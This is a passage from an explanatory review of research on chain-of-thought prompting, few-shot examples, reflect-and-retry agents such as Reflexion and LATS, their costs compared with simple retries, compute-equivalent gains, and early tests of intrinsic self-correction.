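This training removes the need for the instruction, but the model still writes out the steps, and the user still pays and waits for them. Other research tries to train models to answer well without writing the steps. In implicit chain of thought, a trainer might start with full worked solutions and delete their steps a few at a time, until the model sees only questions and answers. "Distilling System 2 into System 1", whose title uses psychologists' labels for slow and fast thinking, has a model answer questions using written reasoning, then trains it to produce the same answers without any.

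These methods train a model to answer immediately, which is harder than making the instruction redundant because the model loses the extra computation that written steps provide. Training can help it use its layers better or memorise common cases, but can't remove the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal described for transformers without a chain of thought.

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the steps matter during training. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on the GSM8K training problems, using a different style of solution for each copy.

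| Text before the answer in training | Average length of solution in tokens | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 14.9% |
| Filler text | 23 | 16.5% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 43 | 44.6% |
| One or two sentences of explanation | 94 | 59.0% |
| Unrestricted, by the larger Gemma-3 27B | 222 | 67.5% |
| Unrestricted, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 651 | 66.7% |
| Short explanation plus eight irrelevant steps | 879 | 23.0% |

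When trained without steps, the model scored less than a quarter of what it scored when trained with full steps. The filler result also strengthens the evidence from Wei and colleagues' test with dots, because this model had trained with its filler and still gained only 1.5 points. But the filler was short, so it didn't give the model as much extra computation as a real solution would. Tripling the length of a good solution brought no gain, and irrelevant steps removed most of the benefit.

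Prasad and colleagues also measured how many adjustable parameters the model needed to fit the training problems to a common standard. It needed about 5.2 billion when trained on answers alone and about 2 million when trained on Gemma-3 27B's solutions. The written steps evidently turn a hard mapping from question to answer into a series of easy ones. The 14.9% is not an upper limit for internalised reasoning, because this was ordinary fine-tuning, and a serious attempt could remove the steps gradually or train on many more answers.

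### ChatGPT with and without the sentence

*When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, April 2023) repeated the zero-shot experiment of Kojima and colleagues on ChatGPT and added the missing baseline, a prompt containing only the question, to which ChatGPT gave its default reply. The other two prompts added either "Let's think step by step" or a cue that asked only for the answer.

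On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored 74.4% with the sentence. The effect of the sentence depends entirely on which of the other scores one subtracts:

| Baseline | Baseline score | With the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue for the answer only | 44.0% | 74.4% | +30.4 |
| Question alone | 75.8% | 74.4% | −1.4 |

A drop of 1.4 points is about 18 questions on a test the size of GSM8K, and less than one standard error if the runs were independent. That is too small a difference to show that the sentence did harm.

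ChatGPT's gain of 30.4 points over the answer cue nearly matches what Kojima and colleagues found for GPT-3 on the same dataset. In log-odds, ChatGPT's gain is somewhat smaller, 1.3 against 1.8. Written reasoning still helped a great deal by either measure, but ChatGPT had started to write it without the step-by-step instruction.

Chen and colleagues contrast their result with GPT-3's large gain on MultiArith, but that gain was measured against a prompt with an answer cue. There was no score for the question alone, and GPT-3 may have written some steps by default as well. These experiments therefore can't separate how much of the apparent decline in the instruction's benefit between the two models came from training and how much came from the new baseline.

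ChatGPT did not work step by step by default on every task. Chen and colleagues also tested it on last-letter concatenation, which means joining the last letters of the words in a name. It could work through the letters one at a time but almost never did so unless asked. It scored 2.6% with the question alone and 70.4% when the step-by-step instruction was added.

Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic datasets together with the step-by-step instruction, and that the model had memorised the link so well that it worked step by step even without the instruction. They add that researchers could use this behaviour to check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset and instruction.

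The suggestion was reasonable, because Chung and colleagues had openly trained models in much this way, and few people would think to include an artificial task like last-letter concatenation. But Chen and colleagues inferred it from ChatGPT's replies, without access to the training data, and other kinds of training could have produced the same replies. Textbooks and websites contain many worked solutions to arithmetic problems but few for joining up last letters. The people who rated ChatGPT's replies during training may also have preferred maths answers that showed the working. Either could lead a model to reason through arithmetic problems in general without any training on GSM8K.

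The experiment showed that ChatGPT reasoned step by step without being told to on some tasks and not on others. It didn't show which training data caused this, and the evidence is too weak to support the proposed check for leaked datasets. Testing ChatGPT on arithmetic problems written after its training ended would help to separate a general habit of reasoning step by step from memory of particular questions. If it reasoned through those problems too, its behaviour on GSM8K would be poor evidence that it had trained on GSM8K.

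### A simple model of redundancy

A short formula, offered here only as an illustration, shows how the instruction can lose its value while reasoning keeps its own. Suppose that a model reasons before answering with probability r when the prompt doesn't mention reasoning. It is right with probability a when it reasons and b when it doesn't, and the instruction makes it reason every time. Then:

accuracy by default = ra + (1 − r)b

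accuracy with the instruction = a

gain from the instruction = (1 − r)(a − b)

Suppose a model is 80% accurate when it reasons step by step and 30% accurate when it answers directly. If it reasons unprompted 10% of the time, the step-by-step instruction raises its accuracy by 45 percentage points. The gain falls to 25 points if it reasons unprompted half the time, and to 2.5 points if it does so 95% of the time. The gain over a forced direct answer is 50 points in all three cases, because training has changed only how often the model reasons unprompted.

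The last-letter scores give a rough estimate of r for ChatGPT. If it never succeeded without reasoning, then r × 70.4% = 2.6%, so r was about 4%. Any success without reasoning would make r lower. On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored slightly higher by default than with the instruction, which implies an r of just over 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the excess must come from noise or something the formula leaves out.

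It leaves out the possibility that an instruction changes the quality of the reasoning. Let a₀ be the accuracy when the model reasons of its own accord and a₁ the accuracy when it follows the prompt. The gain becomes

(1 − r)(a₁ − b) + r(a₁ − a₀).

The added term covers the replies that would have contained reasoning even without the instruction. When r is close to 1, this term is almost all that remains. It is negative if the model reasons worse when asked to than on its own.

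The formula also assumes that the instruction always works, so it overstates the benefit when the instruction sometimes fails, as Kim and colleagues found with Flan-T5. It also treats r as the same for every question. A model might skip the reasoning mainly on easy questions that it can get right at once, and the instruction would then add less than the formula predicts.

### The sentence on three later models

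In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three differently trained models on GSM8K: Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta; Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba with stronger reasoning; and Mathstral-7B, which the French company Mistral tuned for mathematics. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply instead of in the question, so the model had to continue from there.

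They also tried one to sixteen solved examples, either human-written ones from GSM8K's training set or ones the model generated. The table gives the best score for each kind.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathstral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 67.3% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| With the sentence | 81.4% | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| Human-written examples | 80.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| The model's own default solutions | 77.7% | 89.6% | 83.6% |
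| The model's own solutions, written with the sentence | 84.4% | 91.6% | 85.5% |

The sentence added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 each for Qwen and Mathstral. The formula predicts this pattern if specialised training had made unprompted reasoning nearly universal in Qwen and Mathstral but not in Llama. If Llama's gain came entirely from replies that would otherwise have lacked reasoning, it must have skipped the reasoning on at least 17% of the questions (14.1 divided by 81.4). For the other two models, the minimum is under 3%. Pushkin and colleagues don't report how often each model reasoned, so these figures are estimates.

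Pushkin and colleagues show one of Llama's failures. The problem mixes 9 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water with 15 litres of another that is three-fifths water, and asks for the total amount of water. Mathstral worked through it and got 15 litres. Llama opened with "16 liters" and then began to calculate. It reached the correct total along the way, but ended by confirming its first answer. A reply like this counts as a direct answer even though it contains plenty of reasoning, because the reasoning comes after the answer. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to bring out the difference, and Llama reasoned properly on others. Starting Llama's reply with "Let's think step by step" leaves it little chance to open with a number.

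Llama's gain is far too large to be noise. The gains of 2.3 points are less certain, because each is only about 30 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Pushkin and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, but the runs differed in which examples the prompt included, and these prompts included no examples.

### When examples become a distraction

The same human-written examples raised Llama's score by 13 points over its default and lowered Mathstral's by nearly 10. The Mathstral figure comes from the best of twenty combinations of format, scoring method and number of examples, so a typical combination lowered its score by more.

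Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows the model that it should reason and how, but it also pushes the model to adopt someone else's style, follow a particular answer format and relate the new problem to unrelated ones. The guidance outweighs these distractions for a model that wouldn't otherwise have reasoned, while a model that already reasons well gets only the distractions. In the extended formula, r is close to 1 for Mathstral, and a₁ is well below a₀.

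The results with model-generated examples support this account. Mathstral scored 83.6% when the examples were its own solutions, almost the same as the 83.8% it scored with the question alone. The drop in accuracy with human-written examples must therefore come mainly from the kind of example, not from having examples in the prompt. Llama's default solutions were often poor, and it did better with human-written examples than with its own, except when its own were generated from prompts that included the step-by-step instruction.

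The experiment doesn't separate the demands of style, format and context very well. Format clearly mattered for Qwen, whose best score with human-written examples was 87.6% without an instruction about the answer format and 84.0% with one. Mathstral did slightly better with the format instruction, so format is unlikely to explain its loss. Style is a better explanation, because GSM8K's human-written solutions are terse and a model that copies them writes fewer steps than it would by default. Prasad and colleagues found that very short solutions made far worse training material than full ones, and they may make worse prompt examples for the same reason. Pushkin and colleagues did not test this directly.

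Scoring can also make examples look more useful than they are. GSM8K's solutions mark the final answer with hash signs. A program that looked for this mark scored Qwen at 3.0% with one example in the prompt and 81.1% with sixteen, but 96.5% of the replies to the one-example prompt had no answer in the expected format. When Pushkin and colleagues asked the model to extract the final number from the same solutions, the score was 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen. The extra examples had taught Qwen how to format its answers, while its accuracy fell slightly.

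This affects published comparisons, because developers commonly report GSM8K scores with human-written examples. Mistral's official figure for Mathstral was 77.1%. Pushkin and colleagues couldn't reproduce it, and they got a higher score by asking the question alone. A researcher who used 74.2% as the baseline for a new prompting method could report a gain of almost 10 points even if the method only restored the model's default reply.

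Pushkin and colleagues expect models eventually to do best with no guidance. Their results don't show this yet, since the step-by-step instruction raised the score of every model they tested. They tested only school arithmetic, on small models that were about two years old when the paper appeared in August 2026. None of these is a reasoning model like o1 or R1, which have had much heavier training of this kind and need their own prompt tests.

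### Which models still learn from examples

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Every prompt included the words "Please reason step by step", so the study measures what examples add to that instruction and can't show whether the instruction itself had become redundant.

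For recent models, the examples added essentially nothing. Cheng and colleagues tried several published methods for choosing them, and the few improvements on GSM8K were about 0.2 points. A difference that small means little. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, missed 183 GSM8K questions with the instruction alone and 182 with eight examples, but only 91 questions were on both lists. Because the lists differed so much, the 95% interval around the one-question difference extends about 2 points in each direction. Pushkin and colleagues found a similar result, with Llama scoring 81.4% with the instruction and at most 80.3% with human-written examples.

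Cheng and colleagues also found a scoring error in popular testing software, which took the last number in a reply as the answer. Their prompt told models to put the answer in a box, so a model that wrote another number after the box lost the point. Correcting the error for prompts without examples raised their scores above all the others. That comparison was unfair because the other scores had not been corrected, but the later experiments scored both kinds of prompt correctly and the examples still didn't help.

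Example solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, a larger Alibaba model, generally worked modestly better than the traditional ones, and occasionally beat the instruction alone. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the solutions with "XXX" or shuffled the words, accuracy hardly fell in most settings, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model. They concluded that strong models largely ignore examples. They also cite maps of one model's attention, but those maps can't show on their own how much the examples influenced its answers.

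This account conflicts with that of Pushkin and colleagues, because a model that ignored its examples could not be distracted by them. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues ran their noise tests on Qwen2.5, which lost little in Pushkin and colleagues' study when it had no format instruction to follow. Mathstral had the large loss in that study. Cheng and colleagues also note that another Mistral model, Ministral-8B, seemed to copy the simplified reasoning in the examples and perform worse as a result. Some models probably imitate examples more than others, depending on how their developers trained them.

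Older and weaker models did learn from examples. Llama-2-7B, the first Qwen-7B and the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 all scored much better with them. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them, and it has about a fifth of the parameters of the first Qwen-7B, so size can't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models have seen large amounts of worked reasoning during training. Like Chen and colleagues, they infer this from how the models behave, but the comparison between two generations of Qwen strengthens the inference.

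## Agents that reflect and retry, and what the retries cost, 2023 to 2024

Step-by-step prompting lets a model work through a problem before it answers, but the model still answers only once. In 2023, several groups had models attempt a task, find out what went wrong and try again in a loop, and reported large gains, especially on coding tests. But their main comparisons often gave the agent several attempts and the baseline one, so the gains could have come from the extra attempts rather than the reflection. When later studies gave the baseline more attempts too, much of the advantage disappeared.

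### How Reflexion works

The best-known loop of this kind comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It has five steps:

1. A model attempts the task, using either a chain of thought or the ReAct loop.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. This can be a simple rule, a program or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads it together with the verdict and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do next time.
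4. The software stores the note in a memory that holds only the last one to three notes, to keep the prompt short.
5. The model starts the task again with the notes in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

The weights never change, so anything the model learns from a failure has to fit in the notes.

One of Shinn and colleagues' examples comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found a mug on desk 1, which also had a lamp, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. Afterward it wrote a note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, still picked up the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location. The software had reset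 the room to the same state, so the agent began its second attempt already knowing where things were.

### Feedback on chores and questions

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong. Shinn and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than ReAct alone. This comparison was better controlled than most because ReAct also restarted after each failure. ReAct stopped improving after six or seven trials, so Reflexion's notes seem to have helped beyond the effect of restarting.

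On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia pages, the software checked each answer against the correct one and gave the agent the result. GPT-4's score with ReAct rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. When the prompt supplied the relevant Wikipedia text and the model used a chain of thought, its score rose from 68% to 80%. Access to the correct answers helps the agent know when to try again and keeps it from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but someone asking a real question has no answer key.

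Plain retries on HotpotQA solved none of the questions that the model had failed at first. This is surprising because Shinn and colleagues sampled with enough randomness for answers to vary. In a further test, they compared retries that included the previous attempt in the prompt with retries that also included a written note. Adding the note raised accuracy by another 8 points, or 8 questions.

Reflexion did not help in other settings. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its notes were unhelpful. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, scored 26% on a coding test with or without Reflexion.

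### Tests that the model writes for itself

That coding test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem describes a function, usually with a few example inputs and outputs, and separate tests check the model's code. Reflexion's main result was a score of 91.0% with GPT-4, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 with a single attempt.

The agent couldn't see the official tests, so it wrote up to six of its own and ran its program on them. The interpreter's output is outside feedback, but the expected answers in the tests come from the model. If the model misunderstands the problem, the program and its tests may contain the same mistake. Shinn and colleagues measured how often the model's tests were misleading:

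| Problems | One attempt | Reflexion | Programs that passed the model's tests but were wrong | Programs that failed the model's tests but were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

The second-to-last column is a share of the programs that passed, and the last column is a share of those that failed. MBPP is another collection of short programming problems, and Rust is a programming language with a strict compiler.

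Reflexion lowered the score on the Python version of MBPP. Only 84% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were correct, which left little room to improve on a baseline of 80%. Most of the programs that failed those tests were also correct, and Reflexion tried to repair them unnecessarily. On the Rust version, the same share of passing programs was correct, but the baseline was only 71%, so Reflexion could still raise the score.

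Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using the 50 hardest Rust problems. GPT-4 scored 60% with one attempt, 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no written reflection, and 68% with both. They concluded that both parts are necessary. The scores fit that conclusion, but each 8-point difference is only four problems, and the standard error of a score near 60% on 50 problems is about 7 points.

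### Self-Refine and tree search

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler loop with three prompts. The model drafts an answer, gives feedback on the draft, then rewrites it using the feedback. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and the model gives a bland reply. The model then notes in its feedback that the reply contains no information about the game, and writes a more engaging revision. The feedback and revision steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds or, as *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, until the output stops improving.

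In this loop, the model that wrote the draft also provides all the feedback. That may be enough to make a reply friendlier or a program faster, since a reader can often see a weakness in a draft without new information. It is less clear whether a model can find its own reasoning errors this way, and later experiments tested this directly.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) combines reflection with a search over many possible attempts. Zhou, Yan and colleagues introduced it in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), basing it on Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores promising moves more deeply than poor ones. Each branch of the tree is a different next action or a different version of a program. The software chooses which branch to extend by estimating how promising each one is, using outside feedback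 on the agent's actions, the model's own rating, and the model's reflections on earlier failures. On coding problems, the outside feedback comes from running the program on tests, some of which the model writes itself.

Davidson and colleagues estimated from the search settings that such a search on HumanEval takes 80 calls to the model instead of one. The tree was up to eight levels deep with five branches sampled at each level, and every branch needed one call to write the program and another to reflect on it (8 × 5 × 2 = 80).

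LATS raised scores on several kinds of task. On HotpotQA it reached 71%, compared with 32% for ReAct. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt, although OpenAI had invested much less in GPT-3.5. In 2024 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and well-known teacher, made this kind of result famous by claiming that GPT-3.5 in an agent loop outperforms GPT-4 without one. If that were generally true, developers could gain more by improving the loop than by waiting for the next model.

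### What extra attempts do on their own

A loop can raise a score even if the model learns nothing from its failures. If its attempts are independent and a reliable test picks out a successful one, a model that solves a task with probability p per attempt solves it within k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If its attempts are independent and a reliable check can identify a success, a model that succeeds 67% of the time on one attempt will succeed 96% of the time with three (1 − 0.33³). Retrying without reflection can therefore add 29 points.

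In practice, attempts by the same model are not independent. Some tasks are easy for it and others are nearly impossible, so a failure on the first attempt is evidence that the next one will fail too. Each of these three invented benchmarks gives an average of 67% on a single attempt:

| Chance of success on each task | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 67% on every task | 67% | 96% |
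| 95% on half the tasks, 39% on the other half | 67% | 89% |
| 100% on 67% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 67% | 67% |

Retries help less when a benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. Applying the formula to the benchmark's average score therefore gives an upper limit, reached only if all the tasks are equally hard for the model.

An agent that retries with its earlier work in its prompt may repeat a mistaken approach or avoid it, so its attempts can depend on each other. Reflection is useful if reading about a failure makes the next attempt better than a fresh one would have been.

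The test that picks the winner matters as well. Suppose that it accepts every right program but also a share f of the wrong ones, and that the loop stops at the first program it accepts. With unlimited independent attempts, the chance that the accepted program is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If f is 10%, this comes to 95% for a task with p = 67%, but only 53% for a task with p = 10%. A weak test does the most damage on hard tasks, because the model produces many wrong programs before a right one, and each wrong one might pass the test.

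### Repairing a program or writing a new one

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared attempts that used feedback with fresh attempts, allowing each method to generate the same number of programs. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, a small open model from Meta, on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder set that includes competition questions.

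In the repair method, the model writes several programs and the software runs them on the problem's tests. For each failing program, the model receives the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a repaired version. With n initial programs and m repairs of each, the total is n + nm programs. The baseline generates the same number of programs from scratch. Either method succeeds if any of its programs passes all the tests, so the comparison depends only on which method is more likely to produce a correct program.

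Repair worked better when GPT-4 made more varied first attempts and fewer repairs to each, probably because at least one attempt was then likely to be close to a solution. When it wrote ten programs for an APPS problem and repaired each once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two and repaired each ten times, the rate was 0.97 times that of writing 22 fresh programs.

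At the best settings, repair raised GPT-4's success rate on APPS by up to 8%. On HumanEval, it raised Code Llama's by up to 10% and GPT-3.5's by up to 3%, as GPT-3.5 had little room to improve. These gains are relative, so a rise of 8% could mean going from 50% to 54%. GPT-3.5 improved very little on APPS as a whole but gained up to 34% on the competition problems, presumably from a low base. At small budgets, generating new programs often worked as well as repairing failed ones, or better.

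Comparing the methods by number of programs slightly favours repair, because that count leaves out the explanations the model writes. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison counting all the tokens the model wrote, and the overall trends stayed the same. They suggest that repair rarely wins by much because a model is better at repairing its programs on easy problems, which it is also likely to solve by starting afresh.

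Better explanations made repair much more effective. When GPT-4 explained the errors in GPT-3.5's programs on APPS, GPT-3.5 beat both its own repairs and fresh programs at every budget. Olausson and colleagues then asked 16 programmers to explain the errors in 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, and had GPT-4 write repairs from their explanations and from its own. The table gives the share of repaired programs that passed the tests:

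| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations of why a program failed were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, but GPT-4's explanations never expressed uncertainty. Both had test results showing that a program had failed, but GPT-4 was much worse at working out why. This is a limit of models from early 2023, and a model that debugs better could gain more from repair.

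### Reflexion and LATS against simple retries

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested complete agents from other papers. They reran Reflexion, LATS and LDB, which follows a program step by step as it runs to find the error, on HumanEval. They compared these with three simple methods that involve no reflection:

- Retry runs the model up to five times and stops when a program passes the example tests in the problem.
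- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time a program fails the example tests, ending with GPT-4.

They ran nearly every setup five times and recorded the average accuracy and the total cost for all 164 problems. To check that the results didn't depend on one version of the models, they repeated everything with versions from June 2023.

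| Set-up | Accuracy, 2024 models | Cost | Accuracy, June 2023 models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 | 75.2% | $0.04 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 | 82.1% | $0.68 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 | 77.4% | $8.97 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 87.6% | $0.42 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
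| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 | 83.5% | $360.02 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 | 91.2% | $9.31 |

Warming did about as well as the best agent, LDB, for well under half the cost. Reflexion and LATS scored below a single attempt by GPT-4 with both versions of the models, and with the 2024 models LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had proposed an agent and compared it with any of these simple methods on HumanEval.

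Reflexion scored surprisingly low, given that Shinn and colleagues had reported 91.0%. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, its best run reached 82.3%, below the 84.8% of plain GPT-4's worst run. A plausible cause is that Reflexion depends on tests the model writes, which may send a correct program back for repair, whereas the simple methods stop when a program passes the correct examples given in the problem. Reflexion also ran for at most two rounds. Kapoor and colleagues found other problems with published scores, including that LATS had counted some wrong solutions as right. Published scores were also often higher than the best of the five runs Kapoor and colleagues did themselves.

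Retries are also far from independent attempts. GPT-4 solved 89.6% of the problems on one attempt, so five independent attempts with a perfect test would solve nearly all of them, but Retry reached only 92.0%. Part of the shortfall comes from sampling at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time, and part comes from programs that pass the examples but fail the official tests. Raising the temperature helped only a little, so most of the remaining problems were probably ones that GPT-4 could rarely solve.

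This comparison doesn't support Ng's claim. The agents that used only GPT-3.5 gained 2 to 7 points over a single attempt but remained 4 to 9 points below plain GPT-4. LATS with GPT-3.5 also cost about five times as much as one attempt with the 2024 version of GPT-4. The result depends heavily on which score is used for plain GPT-4. The 80.4% from LATS would have narrowly beaten the 80.1% that Shinn and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023, but OpenAI's later versions scored much higher on a single attempt. HumanEval problems may have been in the newer versions' training data, which was one reason for repeating the test with older versions.

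Running the program and trying again clearly helps. With the 2024 models, warming raised GPT-4's score by 3.6 points and cost about a quarter more. The evidence for written reflection is weaker, and Kapoor and colleagues consider its value for coding an open question. HumanEval is a poor test of this because GPT-4 failed only about 17 of the 164 problems on its first attempt. Reflection might help more on longer tasks where a failed attempt reveals something about the environment, as in the ALFWorld example. Shinn and colleagues did compare reflection with restarts without notes there, but they counted trials rather than money. For short programs, Olausson and colleagues' results suggest that repair helps modestly if the model makes enough varied first attempts.

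### Converting gains into training computation

Points on HumanEval, HotpotQA and a maths test don't measure the same thing, so it is hard to say which technique helped more. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement without the technique. In principle, a researcher would measure it like this:

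1. Train a model with an amount of computation C and record its score.
2. Apply the technique and record the higher score.
3. Find the amount of computation C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published scores and ran no experiments. Where possible, they found a small model that used a technique and beat a larger model that didn't. If the larger model took 26 times as much training computation, the technique improved performance at least as much as a 26-fold increase in computation would. The gain could be greater, because the small model might have beaten an even larger one.

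In other cases they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. If multiplying the computation by r adds d points, and the technique adds g points, the technique is worth

r^(g/d).

If a tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points and a technique adds 7, the technique is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(7/10), or about 5. One real example involves verifiers, which are models that rate proposed solutions to maths problems. Training the verifier on human checks of every step, instead of on final answers alone, added 8 points. Using about 200 times more pretraining computation had added 20 points, so the change was equivalent to multiplying pretraining computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

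The estimates cover an enormous range, even for a single technique:

| Technique | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Translation | 1 (no gain) | 1 |
| The same | Facts and maths | more than 20 | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Everyday physics | about 2 | between 5 and 50 |
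| The same | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | more than 26 | between 5 and 50 |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K | about 9 | up to 10 |
| The same | Joining the last letters of words | more than 67 | up to 10 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | GSM8K | more than 26 | 200 |
| LATS | HumanEval | more than 10 | about 80 |
| Training to follow instructions, with human ratings | Human preference | more than 3,900 | 1 |

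The figure for LATS is based on the finding that GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 without it, and on common estimates that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train. OpenAI has not published the training computation for either model. For HotpotQA, Davidson and colleagues estimated a factor of about 400 by drawing a line through just two models, and they call this estimate very uncertain.

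### Weaknesses of the measure

The formula's result depends heavily on how much extra training computation improves the score. If tenfold computation adds 10 points, a technique that adds 7 points is worth a factor of about 5, but if tenfold computation adds only 2 points, the same technique is worth a factor of more than 3,000. A huge figure can therefore reflect how little larger models improve on that benchmark rather than how powerful the technique is. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on carefully cleaned science papers. On the MATH benchmark, their formula gave 1.2 million for this training combined with majority voting. They considered such values implausible.

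The choice of comparison models can also distort the result. Google undertrained the largest PaLM model for its size, so it scored lower than a model trained with that much computation could have. This makes chain of thought look more valuable by comparison, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with a later family of models. The measure is often meaningless for agents that browse the web or run code, because no amount of training would let a model do these things without the software.

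Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the whole collection is informative. Averaging many estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when researchers publish on the benchmarks where their technique looks best, a problem Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who combines several techniques also can't simply multiply their factors, since two techniques may fix the same errors.

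Kapoor and colleagues' scores allow a rough check on the estimate that LATS is equivalent to about ten times the computation. With the June 2023 models, GPT-4 scored 11.3 points above GPT-3.5, and LATS added 2.2 points to GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 took ten times the computation of GPT-3.5, LATS was equivalent to multiplying computation by 10^(2.2/11.3), or about 1.6. With the 2024 models the factor is about 2.6, although the tenfold ratio between models is even less certain for those. Both factors are far below 10, but Gundlach, Brown and colleagues still cited the original estimate in a 2026 post on scaffolds.

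A high compute-equivalent gain also doesn't show that reflection was responsible, because plain sampling can produce one. With AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, a model with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much computation to train, so drawing a thousand times as many samples was worth more than a 100-fold increase in training computation. Unlike extra training, which the developer pays for once, extra samples add to the cost of every problem.

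## Whether models can correct themselves without outside feedback, 2023 to 2026

The retry agents of 2023 usually had outside feedback, such as test results or an answer key. A user who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" provides neither, so the model has only the question and its own earlier reply to work from. Researchers call revision in this setting intrinsic self-correction. Prompting models to do it has mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, but models trained specifically to revise have done better.

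### Taking away the answer key

Reflexion's loop on HotpotQA used an answer key to decide when to stop, as did RCI, a similar method from 2023. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran loops like these with and without the key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds.

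| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

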